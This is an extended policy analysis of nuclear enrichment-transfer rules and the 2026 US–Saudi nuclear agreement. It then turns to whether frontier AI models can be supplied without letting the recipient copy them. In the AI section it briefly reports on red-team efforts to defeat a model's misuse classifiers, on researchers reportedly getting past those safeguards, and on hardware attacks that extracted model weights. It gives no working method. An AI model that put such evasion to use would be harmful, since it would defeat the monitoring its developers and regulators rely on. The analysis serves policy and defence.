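R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that supply controls cannot reliably keep centrifuges from spreading. Kemp's evidence came mainly from the history of national centrifuge programmes. Many began with small teams and modest workshops, and most produced working machines without substantial foreign help.

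The basic design is also old. After the Second World War, German and Austrian scientists held in the Soviet Union developed a simple centrifuge. One of them, Gernot Zippe, reproduced it at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s and described it in reports that other countries could read. Such machines are inefficient by modern standards, but a weapons programme does not have to compete with Urenco on price. Kemp concluded that many countries could build enough of them for a bomb, and that governments should therefore work harder on the reasons countries want one.

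This is a strong objection to the idea that a supplier can deny the technology to a determined industrial country. If a country can develop an adequate design of its own, withholding a better one under the black-box rule does more to protect the supplier's business than to prevent proliferation.

But a working plant is much harder to build than a working machine. If each machine did half a separative work unit (SWU) a year, roughly the output of the early designs, a country would need about 10,800 machines to do the 5,400 SWU for one bomb in a year. It would have to make them alike, connect them, and keep them running without leaks. It could use fewer machines and wait longer, but that would leave more time for a secret programme to be discovered.

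Most of the early programmes also belonged to countries with good engineers and established industry, such as Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and Japan, so they are an uncertain guide to what a poorer country could do. Pakistan and Iran both started from Khan's European designs. Libya bought equipment from Khan's network but never got a plant working, so outside help does not guarantee success for a country without the skills to use it.

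Kroenig's and Kemp's findings are compatible. Help can make success more likely even if many countries could succeed without it and some could fail with it. Together the findings suggest that denying a country technology mostly delays its weapons programme, probably for longer if its industry is weak. The delay is useful if other governments use it to find the programme or persuade the country to give it up.

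### What can a record with so few sales show?

Comparing sales before and after 2011 reveals almost nothing about the rules' effect, because open sales to newcomers had nearly stopped by then. The absence of sales since 2011 could mean that the rules discouraged buyers, but it could equally mean that few countries wanted a plant or that the few companies able to supply one would have refused anyway.

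The group does not publish figures on refusals, but it says that its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Even a full list would miss many cases, because a government that learns informally that a supplier would refuse has no reason to submit a formal application.

Viski found that countries seeking the technology for weapons had used other methods. They bought dual-use goods, forged documents about the final user, recruited foreign scientists, and worked through middlemen or their own intelligence services. Export controls failed in Pakistan's case, but the use of these methods suggests that these countries did not expect to buy a plant openly. Secret purchasing is slower, and it gives other governments a chance to intercept the goods, as they did with a shipment of centrifuge parts bound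 for Libya in 2003.

The most informative cases had both a willing buyer and a possible seller. In the 1970s, South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan all had a chance to buy French reprocessing plants. American pressure helped stop those sales, and neither South Korea nor Taiwan went on to build a full-scale plant. In the 1990s, Russia dropped a plan to sell Iran a centrifuge plant. These cases are better evidence that supplier restraint works than anything since 2011, though Pakistan and Iran show that a determined government may find another source.

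India is the only country that the 2011 rules themselves may have stopped from importing enrichment or reprocessing technology. In 2012, Viski considered it the only state that had clearly shown it wanted to import the technology from a member. She reported that Russia was negotiating with India, and that the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, had said the new rules would not prevent French sales. No sale is known to have followed. The NPT criterion may have contributed, but France had already privately ruled out such sales and India had its own plants, so the evidence that the rules stopped India is far from conclusive.

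On this evidence, restraint by suppliers since the 1970s has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the 2011 rules have added little to it so far. They mostly formalized what the main suppliers were already doing. Having written rules may still help, because a government under pressure to approve a sale would have to explain to 47 others why it was departing from rules it had accepted. The rules would be tested if a member stood to lose a large contract by following them. No such case had become public before the American negotiations with Saudi Arabia.

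## Is the 2026 US–Saudi nuclear agreement consistent with the rules?

The agreement the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 does not breach the 2011 rules, because it does not authorise any transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology, though it opens a route to one. If the United States supplied an enrichment plant under the agreement's present terms, it would very probably break the condition on inspection in paragraph 6(c), and perhaps the one on export controls.

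### What the two governments signed

The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the 123 agreement on 20 July, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it two days later, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). A separate bilateral safeguards agreement, which covers inspection, accompanies it.

Much of the 123 agreement is ordinary. According to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a critical brief from the Washington research institute FDD, the agreement lasts 30 years, allows sales of reactors and low-enriched uranium, and forbids military use. Saudi Arabia needs American consent to reprocess spent fuel or to transfer what it buys to others. It has the comprehensive safeguards that suppliers require for a reactor sale, so this part of the deal raises little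 difficulty under the rules.

Under the agreement's unusual enrichment provisions, uranium it covers "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2026). (Conversion turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges need.) According to the Association, the study begins as soon as the agreement takes effect. It must cover the commercial case, the proliferation risks and the IAEA's ability to inspect the technology. If the two governments then approved a plant using American technology, it could enrich uranium to 5%. They would need a further study to allow higher levels, up to 20%.

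The published text leaves open who would own and run the plant, and the two governments are to "develop arrangements and procedures" later. Press reports describe a black-box plant that American companies would build and operate. Davenport treats this as one option. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another foreign partner after ten years. Two confidential letters accompany the agreement and may settle some of these points.

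Under the bilateral safeguards agreement, the IAEA would have extra powers at "covered sites", where the United States and Saudi Arabia cooperate. Saudi Arabia would describe the buildings there, report related research and imports, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors could visit at the same short notice as under the Additional Protocol and take environmental samples, but the agreement does not appear to give them access to undeclared locations elsewhere. If a visit left a question open, the two governments would only have to consult the IAEA about how to resolve it. The arrangement would not cover uranium mines and mills that Saudi Arabia ran by itself.

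### Trump's conditions and the review in Congress

On 23 July President Trump posted, "There will be no enrichment of material!" He also wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Neither condition is in the agreement he sent to Congress on 24 August.

*The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* (Squassoni, 2026) offers a charitable explanation for the first statement. Agreements of this kind grant permissions rather than supply equipment, so Trump may have been technically correct that the deal does not provide enrichment. But it does set out how the two governments could later approve enrichment. Trump can keep his promise by refusing consent, but his successor could give it.

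The condition about Israel is also a matter of policy. In August, an official said the pact would take effect only if Saudi Arabia normalised relations with Israel (Gardner, 2026). The Saudi government has not publicly accepted this condition.

Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement, which can take effect unless both chambers pass a resolution against it. Trump could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. House Democrats introduced a resolution in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced another, and on 1 December they expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

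Two days later, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) still forecast that the agreement would come into force in December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the next Congress may be more hostile to the agreement. It could attach conditions to export licences, as an earlier Congress did for nuclear trade with China.

### Checking the deal against each clause

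| Provision | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| NPT membership and compliance | A party, with no evidence of a violation | Yes |
| Safeguards record | No known finding of a serious breach | Yes, on the public record |
| Export controls | Gaps that the US government acknowledges | Probably not |
| Agreement with the supplier | The 123 agreement | Yes, once in force |
| Physical protection and safety | Security commitments in the 123 agreement; safety conventions to be checked | Probably |
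| 6(b), peaceful purpose | No power reactor yet, and threats to match an Iranian bomb | For the United States to judge |
| 6(c), inspection | Comprehensive safeguards, but no Additional Protocol | Probably not |
| 6(d), consultation | Not due until the United States plans a transfer | Open |
| 6(e), multinational plant | American operation reported as an option | Open |
| 7(a), 20% limit | A 5% cap, which could rise to 20% | Yes on the limit; plant design open |
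| 7(b), black box | A ban on sharing restricted data, but no published terms against copying | Partly |
| 7(c) and 7(d), joint development | Possible development work in the United States | Open |
| 7(e) and 7(f), inspection by design and security | No plant design yet | Open |

The export-control criterion is also a problem, although critics have concentrated on the Additional Protocol. In its proliferation assessment, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the US government concedes that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Saudi Arabia could at any time report to the Security Council that its controls are effective, as paragraph 6 requires, but American officials could hardly rely on a report that contradicted their own assessment. Saudi Arabia could fix this by passing the necessary laws and starting to enforce them while the study is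 under way.

Saudi Arabia's safeguards record is limited, though not bad. Until 2024 the country used a small quantities protocol, which spares countries with very little nuclear material from most inspections. It was slow to give this up after work began on a research reactor. According to the US assessment, Saudi Arabia also declined to comment on press reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. Press reports do not count under the safeguards criterion, but an Additional Protocol would give inspectors a way to investigate them.

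The economic case for an enrichment plant is currently weak. Saudi Arabia plans two power reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each, which would need less than a tenth of the enrichment capacity at Eunice. Wright said there was "no reason in the near term to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia". Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would "follow suit as soon as possible".

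In 2008, the United States sought subjective criteria that covered a buyer's reasons for wanting the technology and the stability of its region. These criteria would have counted against Saudi Arabia, but the group's members deleted them. American officials can therefore decide how much weight to give these factors, if any, though the Non-Proliferation Principle still applies.

### Can the bilateral agreement replace an Additional Protocol?

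Without an Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia could qualify only under the exception in paragraph 6(c) for a buyer that does not yet have one but is implementing "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". The United States would have to read that exception as covering countries without a regional arrangement like ABACC.

The argument has some force. The IAEA would carry out the bilateral agreement, and its Board would have to approve it before any cooperation began. Inspectors at a covered enrichment plant would also have some stronger powers than they have in Brazil, such as making most visits at shorter notice.

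But "pending this" implies that a protocol should follow. Saudi Arabia resisted one during more than a decade of negotiations, and the agreement does not require it to sign one in the next 30 years. The extra powers also apply only at covered sites, so they would do little to help inspectors find a secret plant. ABACC has the same weakness, but it covers all declared nuclear material in two countries that already had enrichment technology.

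The US government does not seem to have defended the bilateral agreement on these grounds. The Arms Control Association found that the public assessment does not address the departure from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. According to *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), a memo from the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC, the assessment acknowledges that a protocol would give the IAEA "additional confidence in the absence of undeclared nuclear materials".

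The bilateral agreement therefore does not satisfy 6(c) on the better reading. If it did, any supplier could write its own inspection terms with a favoured customer and call them appropriate. The United States could still comply by making a protocol a condition of delivery, the compromise that Hibbs described for Brazil.

### Would a Saudi plant be a black box?

Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, reads the agreement's ban on transferring restricted data as a black-box commitment. Under American law, restricted data includes information about producing enriched uranium, unless the government has declassified it. Even after the United States approved a plant, neither it nor its companies could legally tell the Saudis how the machines work. FDD counters that the agreement has no black-box terms and that the governments would have to negotiate any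 such terms separately.

Each is partly right. The ban keeps design and manufacturing knowledge from the buyer, but it would not stop a host from copying a centrifuge it had seized. 7(b) also calls for conditions against copying. Those conditions would have to cover who installs, guards and removes the machines.

The ban could also make the plant difficult to regulate. Squassoni asks whether sharing classified design information for safety, as happens at Eunice, would be a problem in the Saudi case. American law might forbid sharing even the safety information that 7(b) allows. IAEA inspectors insist on entering the centrifuge halls, so they could see more of the plant than the Saudi officials responsible for its safety.

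The choice of centrifuge matters because a host that seized even a small plant with American machines would have a great deal of enrichment capacity. According to Squassoni, the only American-designed centrifuge now operating in the United States, the AC-100M, has a capacity of 350 SWU. The Iranian machines that most concern US officials have 8 to 10. If those are annual figures, 16 AC-100Ms could in theory do in a year the 5,400 SWU needed for one bomb, while the same work would take at least 540 of the Iranian machines. A working cascade would probably need more.

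American operators would limit what Saudi staff learned on the job, and their presence would follow 6(e)'s advice to encourage foreign participation. But they could not prevent a seizure of the plant, and AIPAC particularly worries that a new Saudi regime might take it over. Squassoni adds that US law imposes sanctions on a country that imports enrichment equipment without multilateral management, and a plant run only by Americans and Saudis might not count as multilaterally managed.

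The study could raise a different problem under 7(c) and 7(d), because it may identify technologies for "further development or demonstration in the United States". If Saudi Arabia became a partner in that work, it might claim the freedom the 2011 rules give cooperative enterprises. The ban on restricted data would then protect the technology better than the suppliers' rules.

### Does signing the agreement break the rules?

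The conditions in paragraph 6 apply when a supplier authorises a transfer. Menton's *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026) points out that the agreement neither obliges the United States to supply sensitive technology nor authorises it to share restricted data. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a Potential US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* likewise finds no advance consent to enrichment. Signing the agreement therefore broke none of the conditions, and neither would bringing it into force. If it takes effect in December 2026 and the study lasts the full two years, the governments could not approve a plant before the end of 2028.

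A breach could happen earlier, during the study. The guidelines cover technology as well as equipment, so an American expert who showed Saudi engineers controlled design information would be making a transfer. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak this way. Doing any demonstration work in the United States should reduce the risk, but visiting engineers might still learn from the work.

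Conversion is easier to share under the group's rules, because the criteria in paragraph 6 cover only enrichment and reprocessing. Nephew sees an advantage in including conversion in the study, because this gives the United States a say before Saudi Arabia can make large amounts of feed for centrifuges. In 2005, Iran's conversion work started the process that brought its case to the Security Council.

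Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026) makes the political complaint that the United States is weakening the credibility of guidelines it led the effort to adopt. The complaint is fair even though no transfer has taken place, because other governments can see that the country that pressed hardest for the inspection condition is prepared to discuss enrichment with a customer that does not meet it.

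### Is the deal better than no deal?

Nephew's strongest argument is that American involvement throughout the programme amounts to a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. Under the agreement, any enrichment that used American technology or material would need US consent, and inspectors would have extra access to the sites. The NPT does not forbid Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium under ordinary safeguards, and Saudi Arabia has sought reactor bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

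Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) also favours accepting the deal and reducing its dangers. Brookings' earlier article *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* called insisting that Saudi Arabia completely renounce enrichment and reprocessing "a non-proliferation loss". That would be true if the Saudis responded by buying reactors from a supplier that set weaker conditions.

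However, the veto applies only to cooperation under the agreement. AGSI notes that future Saudi plants outside the agreement would also be outside its inspection terms. A secret letter reportedly commits Saudi Arabia to American suppliers, but Squassoni doubts that the United States could enforce this. American companies expected to sell reactors to India after the 2008 nuclear deal and have sold none.

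Squassoni's best argument is that Saudi Arabia would not resist an Additional Protocol if a weaker Iran and better relations with Israel had removed its reasons to want a bomb. Brazil has other reasons for refusing one, but its leaders, unlike Saudi Arabia's, have not threatened to match a neighbour's bomb. Squassoni also warns that an open enrichment plant could mask signs of a secret one. Inspectors who found centrifuge parts or traces of enriched uranium, for example, would first have to rule out the open plant as the source.

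Russia and China may well offer reactors on easier terms, but FDD finds no public evidence that either has offered Saudi Arabia enrichment. So the United States may not need to offer it to compete, and doing so could encourage them to do the same. The political scientist Scott Sagan predicts that other exporters will be "incentivized to cut deals with their friends" (CISAC's *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times*).

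The case for cooperating on reactors is therefore stronger than the case for the enrichment provisions. Menton points out that all 123 agreements require American consent for enrichment but do not usually spell out how a partner might get it. The United States could have relied on the usual consent clause, though Saudi Arabia might then have refused to sign.

### The Emirati "gold standard"

American officials and legislators call the UAE's 2009 renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing the gold standard, and often include an Additional Protocol in the term. Menton counts only two of the 26 current US agreements as meeting this standard, those with the UAE and Taiwan, so Saudi Arabia's refusal to renounce enrichment is not unusual. Refusing an Additional Protocol is rarer, since Argentina and Brazil are the only current American partners without one.

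The UAE already meets the inspection condition that Saudi Arabia does not, and a clause in its agreement lets it seek new terms if the United States treats another country in the region more generously. It could now ask for its own joint study. The United States would not have to agree, but would find it hard to explain a refusal to a partner that had accepted stricter terms.

### What can the other suppliers do?

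If the United States decided to supply a plant in breach of 6(c), the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not stop it. The group has no procedure for punishing a member, and the United States could block any decision that required consensus. Russia remained a member after the Tarapur shipment.

Members could object when the United States consulted them under 6(d), and press it to require a protocol before delivery. The United States could also ask for an exemption, as it did for India in 2008. Any other member could block it, but might come under heavy pressure to give way. An exemption would keep the sale within the rules, but it would be the second time the group had changed them to fit an American agreement.

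Members that sit on the IAEA Board have more influence there than in the group. They could withhold approval of the bilateral safeguards agreement unless it gave inspectors wider access, but doing so would also prevent the two countries from cooperating on reactors.

Britain, Germany and the Netherlands could refuse to let Urenco's centrifuges go to Saudi Arabia, since the Washington Agreement bars the United States from passing them on. Australia would probably have a say over SILEX. That would leave the United States with only its own centrifuges to offer, and it already struggles to meet its domestic need for enriched uranium.

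The surest restraint would be an American law prohibiting any enrichment export to a country without an Additional Protocol. This would make the central condition of 6(c) binding on the United States. The bill would need the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

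## Could frontier AI be supplied without letting the recipient copy it?

Companies that sell frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, face a problem like the one in paragraph 7. Some of these models can help people break into computer systems, and a customer with its own copy could ignore the supplier's restrictions. A supplier can fairly reliably prevent customers from copying a model by selling access over the internet, and less reliably by installing a sealed copy in the customer's data centre. Either way, the customer may still be able to imitate the model by training another on its answers.

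The supplier has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run and modify the model. Paragraph 7(b) calls for conditions that "do not permit or enable replication", and both tests work for AI too.

| Form of supply | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Permits replication? | Enables replication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Giving away the design | Usually | Yes |
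| Weights given to one customer under contract | Selling the design against a promise not to copy | No | Yes |
| Sealed copy in the customer's data centre | Black-box plant | No | Not if the protections hold |
| Access over the internet | Selling fuel | No, under the usual terms | Partly, through the answers |

### Handing over the weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an "open-weight" model, meaning one whose weights the developer publishes. With 2.8 trillion weights, it is by far the largest such model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte each, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in under 40 minutes. By contrast, a country with a complete centrifuge design would still have to manufacture thousands of machines.

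Publishing weights is worse than giving away a design in one respect, because weights are the finished product. Someone who has a design still needs a factory to use it, while someone who has weights can copy them without understanding how they work.

Handing over the weights is less serious in another respect, because they do not show how the company chose its data or ran the training. Those methods are the closer counterpart to "enabling" technology in paragraph 7. A centrifuge maker that withholds its methods makes its machines hard to copy. If an AI company kept its training methods secret but handed over the weights, the customer could still make as many copies of the model as it liked, though it could not build a better one.

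The customer's supply of chips limits what it can do with the copies. Chips have to be manufactured, as centrifuges do, and the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China. But the same chips can run many different models, so a customer that already has a large data centre needs no new hardware to run a copied model.

A contract that forbids copying is hard to enforce after the supplier hands over the model. A nuclear supplier can at least ask for its equipment back and count what the customer returns, but a customer that returns a model file may have kept a copy.

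### Selling access

A customer who uses a model over the internet sends requests to a data centre the supplier controls and gets answers back. The model's weights stay in the data centre, just as the centrifuges stay with the seller when a reactor owner buys enriched uranium from abroad.

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company therefore decided against a general release, although its safety policy did not require this decision. It offered the model to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity only. One route was Amazon's cloud service, which gave approved organisations access through a single region in Virginia, according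 to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Approved partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days to investigate misuse.

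The arrangement resembles the second half of 7(a), under which a supplier designs a plant to make reactor fuel even though its machines could enrich uranium further. Anthropic can set a different limit for each group of customers because it runs the model. If customers had the weights, they could run the model without the classifiers.

In tests before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a method that would reliably defeat the classifiers and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning that researchers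 had found a way past the safeguards.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department let some trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 two weeks later. According to the German broadcaster DW, the department lifted the remaining restrictions about three weeks after the order.

No seller of an enrichment plant can withdraw it that quickly. For a supplier worried about misuse, this speed is the best feature of selling access. But the customers who lost Fable 5 in June had done nothing wrong, and a foreign customer may see the risk of a cutoff as a reason to want its own copy, much as Iran cites the uranium it lost from Eurodif as a reason to have its own plant.

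The order also treated access as if it were the technology itself, whereas the nuclear rules control reactor fuel less tightly than enrichment plants. American export law had made a similar distinction. Mayer Brown points out that a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights but not access. The firm also notes that the Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

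### Learning from the answers

A recipient can learn almost nothing from fuel about the centrifuges that produced it, but a developer can use a model's answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes one case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

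Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms when the aim is to build a competing model, so they do not permit this kind of replication. Whether the companies still enable it depends on how much a competitor can learn from their models' outputs.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy and describes intermediaries that hide who is querying the models. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation was groundless and the technique neutral, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation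 claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

There is fairly good evidence of large-scale copying. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) collects Anthropic's own figures, which attribute at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. But those figures only measure how much the companies queried Claude, and SCSP accepts that a shrinking gap in test scores does not establish distillation as the cause.

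A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Beren (2026), whose own company also distils, agrees with them on technical grounds in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren argues that answers taken from another model mostly give a new model its starting point, and that the large gains come from later training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

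The timing of Kimi K3 supports a more modest view of distillation. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on general release for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Fable 5's answers could probably have influenced only the last stages of training, though the older American models on the agencies' list had more time to contribute. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that same month that researchers saw no evidence for the claims about K3.

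Distillation also doesn't fix a follower's shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. So "the core" probably overstates the case. But this hardly matters for 7(b), because even the Chinese developers' defenders accept that access to a model lets a competitor reproduce some of what it can do.

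### A sealed copy in someone else's data centre

Some customers, such as banks, hospitals and governments, cannot or will not send their data to a foreign supplier. The supplier could instead install the model on the customer's machines in a form the customer can use but not read. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the difficulty as mutual distrust. The model's owner fears that whoever runs the machines will steal the weights, and the customer fears for its data.

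Confidential computing uses features of the chips themselves to protect both. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) set out the main steps:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights, sends them to the host, and specifies which software may run them.
2. The host starts its machines in a protected mode. They encrypt the main memory with keys that the host's own operating system never holds.
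3. The chips produce a signed report of what hardware and software is running, a process called attestation.
4. A key authority compares the report with the supplier's specification, and releases the key to the weights only if they match.
5. The machines decrypt the weights inside the protected area. They also encrypt the traffic between the main processor and the AI chips.

This is already a commercial product. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect proprietary models on customers' premises.

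The protections should stop a technician who tries to read the memory or take the weights from a disk. NVIDIA says they do not cover physical attacks, a corrupt administrator at the key authority, or "side channels" (indirect signs of what a chip is doing, such as its timing). A company supplying AI to a bank might accept those gaps, but they matter much more if the possible thief is the host government, which could seize the machines and have its best engineers study them for as long as it liked.

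Two recent papers give further reasons for caution. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the hardware controls which programs can read an AI chip's memory but does not encrypt the weights there, since decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that data passes between the main processor and the AI chip by several routes, over a connection the host controls, so designers have to secure every route.

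A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists new attacks on trusted hardware almost every year, including one in 2024 that extracted a model's weights. In 2022, machines kept passing attestation for months after researchers had disclosed flaws in them. A supplier that relies on attestation therefore also relies on chip makers to withdraw approval promptly from machines with known flaws.

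Suppliers can reduce these risks by controlling the site. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent work that links the attestation report to evidence that it comes from a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. This would make it harder for a host to move the model to a less closely watched site.

One clear advantage of a sealed model over a black-box enrichment plant is that the supplier could disable it remotely. A host that expels the supplier's staff can keep its centrifuges running for years. If a sealed model's machines had to renew their keys regularly, the supplier could refuse to renew them, leaving the host with an encrypted file and some valuable chips. The host could also switch the machines off, but only the supplier could restart the service.

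The same seal makes distillation harder to notice. A supplier that serves a model over the internet sees every request and can look for suspicious patterns, but a sealed model hides the requests from the supplier as well as the weights from the customer. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a compromise that Anthropic is planning, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the requests and answers would stay in the customer's own systems and automated monitoring would examine them there. If the supplier did not fully trust the host, the monitor would need as much protection from tampering as the model.

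### Redrafting paragraph 7

Suppose a supplier and its government agree to host a sealed model in a partner country. Which partners deserve that much trust is a separate question, but the terms could follow 7(a) and 7(b) quite closely:

> **7(a)** Before supplying a sealed model, the supplier should obtain a legally binding promise from the host government that nobody will modify or operate the model, or any model built from its weights or answers, to exceed the capability limit in the annex. The supplier should configure the model to stay below that limit even when users try to evade its safeguards. **7(b)** The supplier should withhold the unencrypted weights, the keys and the training methods, releasing keys only to registered machines that are at the agreed site and running the approved software. It should require those machines to renew the keys every week. Its own staff, or inspectors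 whom both governments accept, should control physical access to the machines. The supplier should also obtain the host's agreement to conditions that neither permit nor enable copying the weights or distilling the model. It should give regulators what they need to assess the model's safety, but not the weights or keys.

The redraft is stricter than the 2011 text in two places. Under the 2011 text, a supplier need only "seek" the host's promise, and should withhold enabling technology "as far as practicable". If a supplier accidentally reveals some centrifuge technology, the buyer still needs years of work to copy the centrifuges. But a single leak of weights gives away the whole model, so an exception for practicability would defeat the rule's purpose.

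The annex would need a number to replace 20%. If the worry is cyberattacks, the annex might allow the model to complete no more than 5% of a secret set of hacking tasks, using specified tools and with expert users trying to bypass the safeguards. Including those users is important. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks with its classifiers on, but nobody in those evaluations was trying to evade the classifiers.

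| Term | Evidence | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Host government's promise | The signed text | Yes |
| Capability limit | Results on the agreed tests | Only for the tasks and methods tested |
| Approved software, registered machines | Attestation reports, site visits | Yes, unless the hardware has a flaw |
| Weekly keys | The key authority's records | Yes, by the supplier |
| Control of access to the machines | Guards, seals and cameras | Yes |
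| No copy of the weights | None that is direct | No |
| No distillation | Patterns in the requests | Partly, if someone can monitor them |

The capability limit is much less exact than the enrichment limit it replaces. Inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and they get the same answer whoever built the plant. AI companies do not yet have a common scale for capability. On one of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic publishes, each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. Even a company's assessment of its own models involves judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research, but was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model.

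Better tests might fix that. The ban on copying is harder to check. When uranium goes missing, a country's accounts no longer match what inspectors find, but copying a set of weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors could confirm that the seals were intact and the keys were in order, but they could only infer from this that no copy existed.

A stolen copy of the model would be easier to hide than a centrifuge plant built from stolen designs. The thief could run it in any data centre with enough chips, and the building would look the same from outside. The redraft therefore has to focus almost entirely on preventing the first theft. It suits a friendly host, where the likely thieves are criminals, foreign spies or a few disloyal employees, but it would not be enough against a hostile government that holds the machines.

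### How long does a copy stay valuable?

AI models become outdated much faster than centrifuges, which can run for decades. A stolen centrifuge design from the 1970s was still useful to Iran in the 2000s. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Mythos Preview in June and had released two further versions by November. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and its predecessor 78.3%. Opus 5.5, an ordinary model, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, higher than the restricted model from a few months earlier.

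Competitors catch up quickly too. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Some of the Chinese models are open-weight, as K3 is, so a partner country that waited a year might be able to download a model as good as the sealed one it had agreed to guard.

A host that seized a sealed model would stop receiving updates, and within a year the model would be outdated. This gives the AI supplier one advantage over a centrifuge manufacturer, whose buyers have no comparable reason to stay on good terms with it.

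But the danger of misuse falls less as a model ages. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. In cybersecurity the danger does fade somewhat, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Even a delay of a few months can therefore be worthwhile, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first for this reason.

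The capability limit would also need frequent revision. The 20% ceiling has lasted since before 2011 because the physics of uranium does not change, but a limit on an AI model could be out of date within a year. If a model with published weights exceeded the limit, the host would be guarding a model less capable than one its neighbours could download, and would have little reason to keep accepting foreign inspectors in its data centre.

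## Could suppliers of frontier AI agree on who qualifies, and keep to it?

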